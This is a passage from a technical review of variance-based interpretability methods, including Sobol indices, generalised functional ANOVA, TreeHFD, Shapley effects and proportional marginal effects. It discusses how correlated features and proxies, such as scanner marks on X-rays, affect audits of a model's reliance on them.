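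Suppose the fixed feature is the letter in the corner of an X-ray. The *baseline* version adds the letter to one reference image and measures its effect. The *marginal* version adds it to X-rays drawn at random, including those from scanners that never print it, and so measures how the model responds to the letter itself. The *conditional* version averages the scores of X-rays that really have the letter, which shows what score to expect when the letter is present. If the network responds only to the scanner's noise pattern, but the letter and the pattern always occur together, the letter has no effect in the first two versions and the same effect as the pattern in the conditional version.

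Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. For a linear model, the baseline and marginal versions also agree if the baseline is the average input. Otherwise the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of zero and mean baselines for integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients between the baseline and the input. For the same model and input, switching between the two baselines could flip the sign of most features' attributions.

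An auditor may choose between marginal and conditional indices without realising it, simply by choosing an estimation method. Pick-freeze with independently drawn features gives marginal indices. Given-data methods use only real inputs, so they estimate conditional indices.

### An interaction that the model does not have

Take $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The output variance is $1+1+2\cdot0.5=3$.

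With conditional sampling, knowing $x_1$ also says something about $x_2$, whose expected value is $0.5x_1$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_1)=1.5x_1$, which has a variance of 2.25, or 75% of the total. The same holds for $x_2$. The two features together explain everything, so the index of the pair is

$$S_{12}=1-0.75-0.75=-0.5 .$$

The model contains no interaction. The pair's index is negative because both first-order indices count the information that the features share, and the pair's index offsets this double counting.

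The total index has the opposite problem. Once $x_2$ is known, only 0.75 of the variance of $x_1$ remains, so the total index of $x_1$ is 25%, a third of its first-order index. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) explains that the first-order index includes the contribution of the dependence and the total index excludes it. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that the first-order indices can therefore add up to more than the total variance, while the total indices can add up to less. In this example, the sums are 150% and 50%.

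Marginal sampling gives the terms $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an interaction term of zero. If the auditor draws the two features independently throughout, the output variance is 2 and each feature accounts for half of it.

Fumagalli and colleagues derived a general formula for what happens in the conditional case. In the game where a set's value is the variance it explains, the Möbius coefficient of $u$ is

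$$m(u)=\operatorname{Var}(f_u)+\sum_{v\cup w=u,\;v\neq w}\operatorname{Cov}(f_v,f_w).$$

The covariances are zero for independent features. In the example, the conditional interaction term is $f-1.5x_1-1.5x_2=-0.5(x_1+x_2)$, which has a variance of 0.75. Adding the covariances, which total −2.25, gives a coefficient of −1.5, or −50% of the output variance. Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergistic if the covariance part is positive and redundant if it is negative.

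Redundancy can also hide a real interaction. If the model includes a product, so that $f=x_1+x_2+\beta x_1x_2$, the pair's conditional variance is $-1.5+0.25\beta^2$. When $\beta$ is about 2.45, the pair's conditional index is zero even though the product accounts for 71% of the output variance in the real data, so an auditor searching for large conditional interactions would miss it. Drawing the features independently gives the pair an index of 75%.

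Correlation can also spread effects to other features. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) compares the marginal and conditional versions on models that predict the time until an event. The marginal version reflected the main effects and interactions the model had learned. The conditional version produced time-dependent effects involving all three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ were correlated.

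Correlation between features can also affect indices that use marginal terms. In the model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues also found that latitude and longitude had strong individual effects and a negative pairwise interaction, which they interpreted as redundancy. They used marginal averages but measured the variances over the real houses, whose features are correlated, so the covariances remained.

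For $x_1+x_2$, that procedure gives a variance of 1 for each feature and 3 for the pair, so the interaction is +33%. With a correlation of −0.5, all three variances would be 1 and the interaction would be −100%. For an additive model, the sign therefore shows only whether the two main effects tend to reinforce or offset each other in the data. Latitude and longitude are negatively correlated in California because the state runs from north-west to south-east. Two separate effects, one lowering prices towards the north and the other towards the east, would therefore be enough to produce a negative figure. To get zero for an additive model, the auditor also has to draw the features independently when measuring the variances.

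### Proxies that always occur together

Drawing features independently causes a different error when proxies occur together. Suppose that one X-ray in ten has the scanner's noise pattern, the letter and the hospital's tag, and that the other nine have none of them. On every real image, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ then equals $x_1$. It also equals the average of the three marks, and the OR. The next table adds each of these rules to an opacity $c$ that is present in half the images and independent of the marks:

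| Rule for the marks | Share of variance, real data | Share of variance, marks drawn independently | Part of the rule's variance from interactions, marks drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 26.5% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Average of the three | 26.5% | 10.7% | 0% |
| OR | 26.5% | 44.1% | 10.3% |
| AND | 26.5% | 0.4% | 97.3% |

Drawing the marks independently puts all three on 0.1% of the audit images instead of 10%, so the AND is almost never true in the audit. If a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year, the rule changes the scores of 10,000 patients, but one would estimate about 100 from the audit.

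Conditional sampling gives the correct combined share but can't distinguish the four rules. For every rule, each mark has an index of 26.5%, each pair −26.5% and the triple +26.5%. The total index of each mark is zero, because the other two marks show whether it is present. An auditor who used conditional total indices to screen out unimportant features would discard all three marks.

Which rule the network learned doesn't affect current patients, but it matters if the marks stop occurring together. If the hospital replaces its scanner but keeps the letter and the tag, a network that learned the AND stops raising these patients' scores, while one that learned the OR continues. The training data don't determine which rule the network learns, since all four fit equally well.

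A practical solution is to estimate a single share for the three marks as a group, which gives the correct 26.5% for all four rules. The auditor can then run the network on all eight combinations of marks to find which rule it uses, and count how often each combination occurs in the hospital's records. For the AND rule, this gives a change of one point on 10% of X-rays.

### Inputs unlike the training data

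Six of those eight combinations never occur in the data, so the network has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, studied this problem for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's error increases. In their example, a model includes both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

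Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect predictor and squared error, a feature's permutation importance is twice its total index before that index is divided by the output variance. The index is the marginal one if the feature is shuffled freely, and the conditional one if it is drawn conditionally on the other features.

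Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 observations of ten features and an output that was a weighted sum of them. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two features instead had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, so the error required both correlation and a flexible model that behaved differently where it had no data.

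A smaller experiment shows how this happens. The output depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, so almost no training points had a high value of one feature and a low value of the other. In those nearly empty regions, each tree in the forest predicted the average output of training points from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it happened to split on. The forest's predictions there therefore depended on both features, although the true output did not. The problem with neural networks was that their predictions in these regions varied greatly from one trained network to the next.

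These responses are properties of the trained models, so a marginal index that detects them describes the function correctly. However, the responses may never affect a real patient.

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) test whether shuffling a feature has forced a random forest to extrapolate. They measure the distance between each shuffled input and the training points the forest uses for that input's prediction, then compare these distances with those from shuffling an added feature of pure noise. In simulations with 500 observations, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of the same angle, which were uncorrelated but completely dependent.

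In another of their simulations, six of the eight features were correlated in groups of three. Free shuffling ranked the two independent features last, but conditional shuffling ranked them first. The test becomes unreliable with many features because all distances then look similar. With 50 to 150 observations, it failed with far fewer features than the thousands found in genetic data.

### Staying closer to the data

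Restricting the shuffling can avoid extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They then add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. If the dependence between the features follows a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion, the new inputs have the same distribution as the real ones.

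One test used a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, fitted to the Boston Housing data. With free shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots. Its importance was about 220, more than twice the variance of the house prices. Restricted shuffling reduced it to 0.72 and reduced the importance of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. SHAP also made the regression extrapolate. In one of its queries, the regression predicted a price of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8, on a scale where the average is 22.5. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest's importances, but for the neural network, the importance of one feature was still about 300% higher with free shuffling than with restricted shuffling.

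Restricted shuffling estimates conditional total indices, so it also has their weakness. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct importance of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though its weight in the model stays at 1. If three marks always occur together, a restricted shuffle cannot change just one of them, so each would have an importance of zero.

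Zhu and Apley (2025) consider this underestimation as serious as extrapolation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* proposes a method meant to avoid both. The method divides the range of a feature into short intervals. For each real input, it moves the feature from one end of its interval to the other, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the output. To measure the main effect, it averages the changes within each interval and adds the averages across the range. To measure the total effect, it links changes from inputs whose other features are similar into many separate curves and computes the variance over all of them. If the feature takes part in no interactions, the curves are identical and the two measures agree.

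For $x_1+x_2$, this method gives each feature an importance of 1 and their interaction an importance of 0 at any correlation. It was also more stable than marginal Shapley values in trained models. Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks on samples of 200 observations with two nearly identical features of similar importance. The most unequal importances were 0.689 and 0.005 with marginal Shapley values, and 0.202 and 0.379 with local effects.

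A second test used 10,000 observations, with a true interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a correlation of 0.9 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The interaction made $x_2$ more important than $x_3$. A neural network, boosted trees and a random forest all predicted about equally well, but shuffling the forest's inputs freely ranked $x_3$ (2.01) above $x_2$ (1.87). Local effects gave the correct order for all three models, with 1.65 for $x_2$ and 1.24 for $x_3$ in the forest.

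Local effects can also reveal interactions in real data. In a neural network that predicted bicycle rentals, the working-day feature had a main effect of 0.09 but a total effect of 0.56. Its strongest interaction was with the hour of the day, because the rush-hour peaks disappeared on non-working days. To check for interactions among three or more features, Zhu and Apley suggest measuring how much of the output variance the main effects and pairwise interactions leave unexplained. The method takes two model calls per observation for each feature. In their examples, it took about three seconds or less per feature, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

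Borgonovo and colleagues also built a total index from local changes, but this index squares each small change without first adding the changes up, so its value depends on the width of the intervals. In the ten-feature simulation, both its values and its ranking were far from correct.

Local effects are less helpful for marks that are either present or absent, because such marks can't be changed by a small amount. Zhu and Apley extend their method to categorical features, but if the marks always occur together, changing any one of them produces a combination outside the data. Hooker and Mentch point out a similar limit for gradients, which can be close to zero at every observed input if the model has a threshold far from the data. A conjunction that no training image triggers is an extreme case, because finding it requires the unfamiliar inputs that these methods avoid.

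### What the function uses and what matters on real data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional sampling is better in general, and finds that a different choice works better in each of its two examples, credit risk and biological discovery. A lender needs to know which inputs the model uses to score an applicant, while a biologist may care more about which genes carry information about a disease, even if the model uses a correlated gene instead.

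*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that could depend on either weight or body mass index. Marginal Shapley values show which of the two the model uses, while conditional values tend to divide the credit between them. This makes marginal values useful for debugging, and an audit for proxies is a similar task. Marginal values are also much simpler to estimate.

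Conditional indices can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a proxy. Suppose a linear model uses only an intended cue, and a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with that cue. By Zhu and Apley's formulas, the proxy's conditional first-order index is 81%. If the model instead uses only the proxy, the cue's index is 81%, so the model could look sound. Fumagalli and colleagues saw this effect in a fitted model with four features, one of them irrelevant. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features had equally high conditional effects when considered alone.

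The conditional total index is zero for the unused feature, but as the three marks show, it can also be zero for a feature the model uses. Retraining without the feature, which Hooker and Mentch recommend, has a similar weakness. If the letter were missing from the training images, a new network could perform just as well by using the noise pattern, whether or not the original network relied on the letter.

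The argument for conditional sampling is that an audit should describe the hospital's actual patients. Conditional sampling also needs no artificial images and doesn't depend on how the network extrapolates. If a group of proxies has a conditional closed index near zero, the average score hardly varies with those proxies in current data, although they could still have opposite effects in different patients that cancel out. A high index is less informative because it could come entirely from an intended cue that is correlated with the proxies.

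To detect a conjunction, an auditor should therefore vary the marks independently or compare all their combinations on the same images. The auditor should then weight each result by how often the combination occurs in the hospital's records, and separately report any effect found only on combinations missing from the data. Such an effect is not evidence that current patients' scores are wrong, but it could matter if the hospital changes its equipment.

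## Can corrected methods tell a proxy from the cue it tracks?

Corrected methods can tell a proxy from the cue it tracks if the data contain some inputs in which the two differ. In that case, a corrected version of functional ANOVA gives an unused proxy a share of zero, even if the proxy correlates strongly with the cue. If the two never differ, we can't tell from the data which one the model uses, and each method divides the credit by its own convention.

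### Orthogonal only to smaller sets

With independent features, every functional ANOVA term is orthogonal to every other term. Correlated features rule this out, because even their main effects correlate with each other. *Generalised functional ANOVA* therefore keeps only the part of the requirement that separates an interaction from the effects of smaller sets:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f_u(X_u)\,g(X_v)\big)=0\quad\text{for every } v\subsetneq u \text{ and every function } g .$$

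This property is *hierarchical orthogonality*. The pair term $f_{12}$ can't correlate with anything computed from $x_1$ alone or from $x_2$ alone, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ may correlate with each other. The idea goes back to Charles Stone's 1994 work. In 2007, Giles Hooker restated it as the optimisation problem of finding the terms that satisfy the constraint and whose sum comes closest to the model's output.

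For $x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, the generalised terms are $x_1$ and $x_2$, without the −50% interaction that conditional sampling produced. Adding the product $\beta x_1x_2$ with $\beta\approx2.45$ gave the pair a conditional index of zero, although the product accounted for 71% of the variance. The generalised interaction accounts for 26%. This is less than 71% because the two features tend to have the same sign, so their product is usually large when $x_1$ is far from zero in either direction. A main effect of $x_1^2$ can predict that part, and the constraint assigns it to the main effects.

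The generalised decomposition assigns zero to a proxy that the model doesn't use. If the model ignores a feature, the auditor can decompose the output without it, and the resulting terms satisfy every constraint. As long as the decomposition is unique, these are the only possible terms, so every term that contains the feature is zero. In a linear model that used only the cue, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the cue had a conditional first-order index of 81%, but its generalised term was zero.

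### What uniqueness requires

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, give a condition under which the terms exist and are unique. Divide the features into any two groups, $u$ and the rest. For some fixed number $M$ between 0 and 1, the joint density $p$ must satisfy

$$p(x)\ \ge\ M\,p_u(x_u)\,p_{-u}(x_{-u}) .$$

Every combination of values must therefore occur at least $M$ times as often as it would if the two groups were independent. A density that stays between two positive constants guarantees this.

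The proof shows that if $n$ terms satisfy the orthogonality constraint, the mean square of their sum is at least $\delta^{\,n-1}$ times the sum of their mean squares, where $\delta=1-\sqrt{1-M}$. The sum can therefore be zero only if every term is zero. But this guarantee weakens quickly as $n$ grows. With three features there are eight terms, and for $M=0.5$ the factor is about 0.0002. Two large terms could then nearly cancel, and small errors in the data could change both a great deal.

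Two correlated normal features fail the condition, because a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$ becomes rarer relative to the independent case as the values become more extreme. Their decomposition is still unique unless the correlation is perfect. In 2025, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues extended the general result to a wider class of distributions.

### Variance shares with covariances

Because terms such as $f_1$ and $f_2$ can correlate, their variances no longer add up to the output variance. Chastaing and colleagues therefore add covariances to the index of each set:

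$$S_u=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_u)+\sum_v\operatorname{Cov}(f_u,f_v)}{\sigma^2},$$

where the sum runs over all sets $v$ that neither contain $u$ nor lie within it. These indices sum to 1 and reduce to the ordinary Sobol indices for independent features. For $x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, each feature has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so each gets 50% of the total variance of 3.

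The indices can be negative. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists this among the problems of this approach. Suppose a score is $c-0.5x$, where $c$ is the strength of an intended cue and $x$ is the strength of a proxy. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so the output variance is 0.35. The proxy's term has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.45 with the cue's term, so the proxy's index is $(0.25-0.45)/0.35$, or −57%. The cue's index is 157%.

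With a weight of −0.9 instead of −0.5, the variance and covariance parts of the proxy's index cancel exactly, so the index is zero even though the model relies heavily on the proxy. To find out whether a model uses a proxy, an auditor should therefore check the variance of the proxy's term as well as the index.

### An explicit solution for categorical features

For a long time, this decomposition was hard to compute, because no formula gave the terms directly. In 2026, Ferrere and colleagues found one for categorical features, meaning those with a fixed list of possible values. It works as follows:

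1. For each set $A$ of features, find the probability $p_A(x_A)$ of each combination of their values.
2. Choose a reference value $r_i$ for each feature. For each set $A$ and each choice $z$ of non-reference values, define the function
$$\phi_A^{(z)}(x)=\frac{\prod_{i\in A}\big(\mathbf 1\{x_i=z_i\}-\mathbf 1\{x_i=r_i\}\big)}{p_A(x_A)} ,$$
where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.
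3. Average the product of every two of these functions over the data to get a matrix $\Gamma$. Average the product of each function with the model's output to get a vector $\mu$.
4. Solve the linear system $\Gamma c=\mu$ for the coefficients $c$.
5. For each set, add up its functions multiplied by their coefficients. The result is the term $f_A$.

The numerator is always −1, 0 or 1, so Ferrere and colleagues describe the function as a signed inverse likelihood. Dividing by the probability makes it orthogonal to functions of smaller sets. For two on/off marks, averaging $\phi_{12}$ times any function $g(x_1)$ weights each combination by its probability, which cancels the denominator. Each value of $g(x_1)$ then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel.

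To see the system remove a correlation, take an opacity $c$ and a letter $x$, each present in half the images. Both are present in 45% of images, both are absent in 45%, and each occurs alone in 5%, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Let the score be $c$, so the model ignores the letter. With "present" as the reference value, the average products with the score are −1 for the opacity's function and −0.8 for the letter's. On these figures the letter looks almost as important as the opacity. But the two functions also overlap, and the system accounts for that:

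$$4a+3.2b=-1,\qquad 3.2a+4b=-0.8 .$$

The solution is $a=-0.25$ and $b=0$, so the letter's entire apparent effect came from its correlation with the opacity. The two effects can be separated because 10% of the images contain only the letter or only the opacity.

The same functions show what correlation does to a real conjunction. For two on/off features, write $\Delta$ for the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. The variance of the generalised interaction is then

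$$\operatorname{Var}(f_{12})=\frac{\Delta^2}{\dfrac1{p_{00}}+\dfrac1{p_{01}}+\dfrac1{p_{10}}+\dfrac1{p_{11}}} ,$$

where $p_{01}$, for example, is the probability that only the second feature is present. This is always less than $\Delta^2$ times the probability of the rarest combination. If the score is the AND of two marks, each present half the time, the interaction has 33% of the variance when they are independent, 9% when their correlation is 0.8, and 1% when it is 0.98. The model and its rule are the same in all three cases.

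For categorical features, uniqueness requires every combination to have a positive probability. The system then has one unknown per combination, and Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact solution at roughly 10,000 combinations. On a laptop, the solution took 0.5 seconds for a dataset with 1,728 combinations of six features and 54 seconds for one with 12,960 combinations of eight features. Fourteen on/off marks produce 16,384 combinations, which exceeds the practical limit.

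### Continuous features

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extend the construction to continuous features, such as brightness. They scale each feature to run from −1 to 1 and replace the signs in the numerator with Legendre polynomials $\phi_m$, a standard family of polynomials that are orthogonal on that interval. For a set $A$ of the $d$ features, with a degree $m_j\ge1$ for each member, the function is, apart from a constant factor,

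$$\frac{1}{p_A(x_A)}\prod_{j\in A}\phi_{m_j}(x_j) .$$

Because there are now infinitely many functions, the coefficients might not be unique, or a tiny change in the output might change them enormously, even if the functions can represent every output. Ferrere and colleagues prove that neither happens, because the functions form a *Riesz basis*. Such a basis need not be orthogonal, but the mean square of any weighted sum of its functions lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squared weights. The proof assumes that the density lies between two positive constants everywhere in the box of possible inputs.

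To make the calculation finite, Ferrere and colleagues keep only sets of up to $K$ features and polynomials of up to degree $M$, then fit the coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares. This requires $\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom dk M^k$ functions. At degree 10, that is 2,881 functions for eight features and sets of up to two, and about 162 million for 100 features and sets of up to three. They never go beyond pairs, so their estimator can't represent a three-way conjunction. With pairs, it is fast, taking between about 0.01 and 11 seconds for each of six datasets with up to 48,842 rows.

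The estimator has no statistical theory yet, as its developers acknowledge, so nobody knows how its error depends on the sample size. In a test with a known answer, it recovered the true main effects, including the zero effect of an unused feature. But that feature had a correlation of only about 0.17 with each of the others, far lower than a troublesome proxy would have with its cue.

A stronger correlation could cause problems when the method divides by densities. The true densities are unknown, so the method estimates them from the data and replaces any value below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to avoid dividing by almost zero. Inputs where a proxy and its cue differ have these low densities, so the replacement reduces the weight of the inputs that could separate the two features.

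### Tree ensembles

If the audited model is a collection of decision trees, the auditor can use the trees' structure. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) starts from the fact that a tree's prediction is constant within each leaf. For a single tree, TreeHFD divides each feature's range into intervals at the values where the tree splits on that feature. Combining the intervals of several features gives a grid of cells. Each term of the decomposition then needs only one number per cell, and orthogonality has to hold only on average within each cell of the grid for a smaller set of features.

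The algorithm computes these numbers by solving one least-squares problem per tree on a sample of real inputs, then adding up the results. It doesn't require the distribution of the inputs, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the sample size. Bénard proves that the estimates converge to the decomposition defined by the grid as the sample grows.

TreeHFD also keeps the property that matters most for proxies. If every tree is the sum of a function of the variables in $I$ and a function of those in $I'$, the method reports only interactions within $I$ or within $I'$. A mark that no tree splits on gets no terms. TreeSHAP, the usual way to compute Shapley values for trees, gave noisier results in Bénard's experiments and could mix main effects with interactions.

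The grid is an approximation, however. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which summarises the algorithm, notes that the error is small if the ensemble is accurate and the input distribution varies little within each cell. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the distribution could vary too much within a wide cell, since the cell may contain both a region with many data points and one with almost none.

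Ferrere and colleagues compared their categorical method with TreeHFD on models with two to ten features. Both methods reproduced the models' outputs and gave similar main effects. The categorical method satisfied the orthogonality constraint to machine precision, while TreeHFD's largest error was about 0.009. Ferrere and colleagues also point out that TreeHFD is practical only for shallow trees. A tree that splits each of three features at nine places already needs 1,000 cells to cover the three features jointly.

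### Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects

Methods from game theory give each feature a single share of the output variance, such as its Shapley effect. These shares are never negative and always add up to 1, even if the features are correlated.

Its weakness appears in the simplest possible model, $Y=X_1$, with a second feature $X_2$ that the model ignores. Both features are normal with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of $\rho$. Knowing only $X_2$, one can predict a share $\rho^2$ of the output variance, so its first-order index is $\rho^2$. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds nothing, so its total index is 0. The Shapley effect is the average of these two cases, because $X_2$ arrives first in half the orders and second in the other half:

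$$\mathrm{Sh}_2=\tfrac12\rho^2+\tfrac12\cdot0=\frac{\rho^2}2 .$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets 40.5% of the variance. Researchers call this "Shapley's joke".

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a different division to avoid it. They use total indices as the values of the coalitions. They also give more weight to orders in which the early coalitions have small total indices. For two features, this amounts to sharing the variance in proportion to the total indices:

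$$\mathrm{PME}_i=\frac{\overline S_i}{\overline S_1+\overline S_2} .$$

For $Y=X_1$, the total indices are $1-\rho^2$ and 0, so the proportional marginal effects assign all the output variance to $X_1$ whenever $|\rho|<1$. Herin and colleagues prove more generally that, if no feature is a deterministic function of the others, the proportional marginal effect is zero for every feature in the largest set not needed to compute the model's output, and positive for every other feature.

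The next table applies the different measures to three scores built from a cue and a proxy with a correlation of 0.9. It shows the share of variance that each measure gives to the proxy:

| Measure | Cue only | Cue + 0.1 × proxy | Proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional first-order index | 81% | 84% | 100% |
| Conditional total index | 0% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Shapley effect | 40.5% | 42.1% | 59.5% |
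| Generalised index, with covariance | 0% | 8.4% | 100% |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |

The Shapley effect barely changes between a model that ignores the proxy and one that uses it a little. Even when the model uses only the proxy, the Shapley effect assigns the cue 40.5%, which could wrongly reassure an auditor. The last two measures identify all three cases but disagree about the middle one, because the generalised index assigns the proxy half of the variance due to the correlation between the two features, whereas the proportional marginal effect depends only on the ratio of the squared weights.

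An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a proxy should therefore choose a measure that gives zero to unused features. The Shapley effect is instead useful for shortening a long list of features. Iooss and Prieur note that a value near zero means a feature has no significant influence, either directly or through its correlations, so an auditor can safely drop it. A lender's regulator may want a positive value for an attribute the model never receives, if the scores differ between groups. The closed index is more direct for this purpose, since the Shapley effect halves the figure in the two-feature example.

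Herin and colleagues recommend reading Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects together. If a proxy has a positive Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, the model doesn't use the proxy but does use something correlated with it. If the *intended cue* shows this pattern, the model gets its information about the cue from another input, and the auditor should look for a proxy.

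Like Shapley effects, proportional marginal effects can't reveal a conjunction. Correlation also makes Shapley effects harder to interpret when a conjunction exists. Iooss and Prieur analysed $X_1+X_2X_3$ for normal features in which only $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated. This resembles a cue plus a conjunction of two marks, one of them correlated with the cue. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 24.5% and a total index of 25.5%. Its Shapley effect is 29.1%, higher than both, although it would always lie between them if the features were independent. Generalised functional ANOVA gives a much clearer result for this model, assigning 50% to $X_1$ and 50% to the interaction of $X_2$ and $X_3$ for any correlation strictly between $-1$ and $1$.

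Both measures also take a lot of computation. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 model calls to estimate Shapley effects for a model with three features. A surrogate fitted to 200 calls gave satisfactory estimates, but such a surrogate could miss a rare rule.

### When the proxy and the cue never separate

Ferrere and colleagues illustrate the limit of all these methods with two on/off features that are always equal. Only two combinations occur, so a constant plus one effect can describe any output. The auditor can attribute that effect to either feature, and both descriptions fit every observation perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help, because the ambiguity comes from the missing combinations.

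Each method still returns an answer, but the answers differ. The categorical method of Ferrere and colleagues adds functions one at a time, starting with single features, and skips any function that the earlier ones can already reproduce. With two equal features, the one listed first therefore gets all the credit. The team's version for on/off features adds an elastic-net penalty, which favours small coefficients and so makes the answer unique. If the auditor fits only main effects, this penalty gives the two equal features the same coefficient. Proportional marginal effects also split the credit equally, so an unused copy of a feature gets half, but it gets nothing if the correlation drops from 1 to 0.999.

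One of Ferrere and colleagues' own tests shows how such a convention could mislead. Their model outputs the sign of $X_1-X_2+0.5X_3$, and in the data $X_3$ always equals $X_2$. The method attributes 78% of the variance to $X_1$, 11% to $X_2$, 11% to their interaction, and none to $X_3$. These figures correctly describe the outputs on the data, but the formula does use $X_3$, with the opposite sign from $X_2$. If $X_2$ were an intended cue and $X_3$ a proxy, the audit would miss the model's use of the proxy.

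A single missing combination is enough to hide an interaction. In another example from Ferrere and colleagues, neither, either but never both of two features can be present. Three combinations occur, and the constant and the two main effects can reproduce any output on them, so the interaction has nothing left to explain. The same happens whichever corner is missing. For a model that computes the AND of two marks, the result depends on the combination that never occurs:

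| Missing combination | What the AND equals on the data | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | $x_1+x_2-1$ | Two main effects |
| Only $x_1$ | $x_1$ | A main effect of $x_1$ |
| Only $x_2$ | $x_2$ | A main effect of $x_2$ |
| Both marks | 0 | No effect |

The situation in the second row could easily arise in a hospital that prints its tag only on X-rays that already have the letter. The last row is the most dangerous case because the model looks harmless until the two marks first occur together.

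Methods that start with small sets report these main effects by design. Ferrere and colleagues defend this preference for the simplest possible decomposition, and it makes sense for summarising a model. But it means that for an auditor looking for conjunctions, finding no interaction is informative only if all the relevant combinations occur in the data, so the auditor should count them before interpreting the result. Combinations are very often missing. On/off columns that encode the values of one category can never be on together, and a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms covers only a tiny fraction of its roughly 100 trillion possible combinations.

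To tell a proxy from the cue it tracks, the auditor needs inputs in which one appears without the other, either from another source or made by editing. Suppose an opacity and a letter always occur together. Images with only the opacity and images with only the letter are enough to distinguish the simplest rules. A model that uses only one of these features responds only to the images that contain it, a model that requires both responds to neither kind, and a model that accepts either responds to both. X-rays from another hospital may include both kinds, but they could also differ in other ways that affect the score.

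Adding mismatched images also makes the generalised decomposition unique again, but its percentages depend on how many the auditor adds. If the model requires both features and the mismatched images are divided equally between the two kinds, the interaction accounts for about 2% of the variance when those images make up 2% of the audit, and about 17% when they make up 20%. The model's responses to the new images don't depend on how many are added, so the auditor should report them directly.

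## What have studies of trained models found?

Single features and pairs account for most of the output variance in many trained models, but not all. Audits of language models have found real interactions between identity labels, but a common test overcounts them. None of the studies described below planted a conjunction of three or more proxies in a trained model and checked whether Sobol indices could recover it.

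### The mean dimension of image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen studied a small convolutional network that correctly labelled 98.5% of 10,000 test images of digits. Its mean dimension before softmax was at most 1.92 for all 13 kinds of random image they tested, from black-and-white noise to images that took each pixel's brightness from real pictures of one digit. They conclude that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time, although it may have a few large high-order interactions.

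The mean dimension $\nu$ limits how large those interactions can be. If sets of $k$ or more features own a share $T$ of the variance, the mean dimension is at least $(1-T)+kT$, so

$$T\le\frac{\nu-1}{k-1}.$$

At a mean dimension of 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most 0.9% of the variance. The limit is 10% for interactions among ten or more pixels and 46% for three or more, so conjunctions of a few features could still account for much of the variance.

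Pixels are also a poor choice of variable for an auditor looking for combinations of marks. A letter that covers 25 black-or-white pixels would appear by chance in about one noise image in 33 million, so the auditor can't use noise images to test whether the letter affects the output. The order of an interaction depends on how the variables are defined. A rule that requires all 25 pixels of the letter involves interactions of up to 25 pixels, but it is a main effect if the auditor treats the letter as one feature.

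*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* gives higher figures for larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 and 8.06 | 19.2% and 21.2% |
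| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

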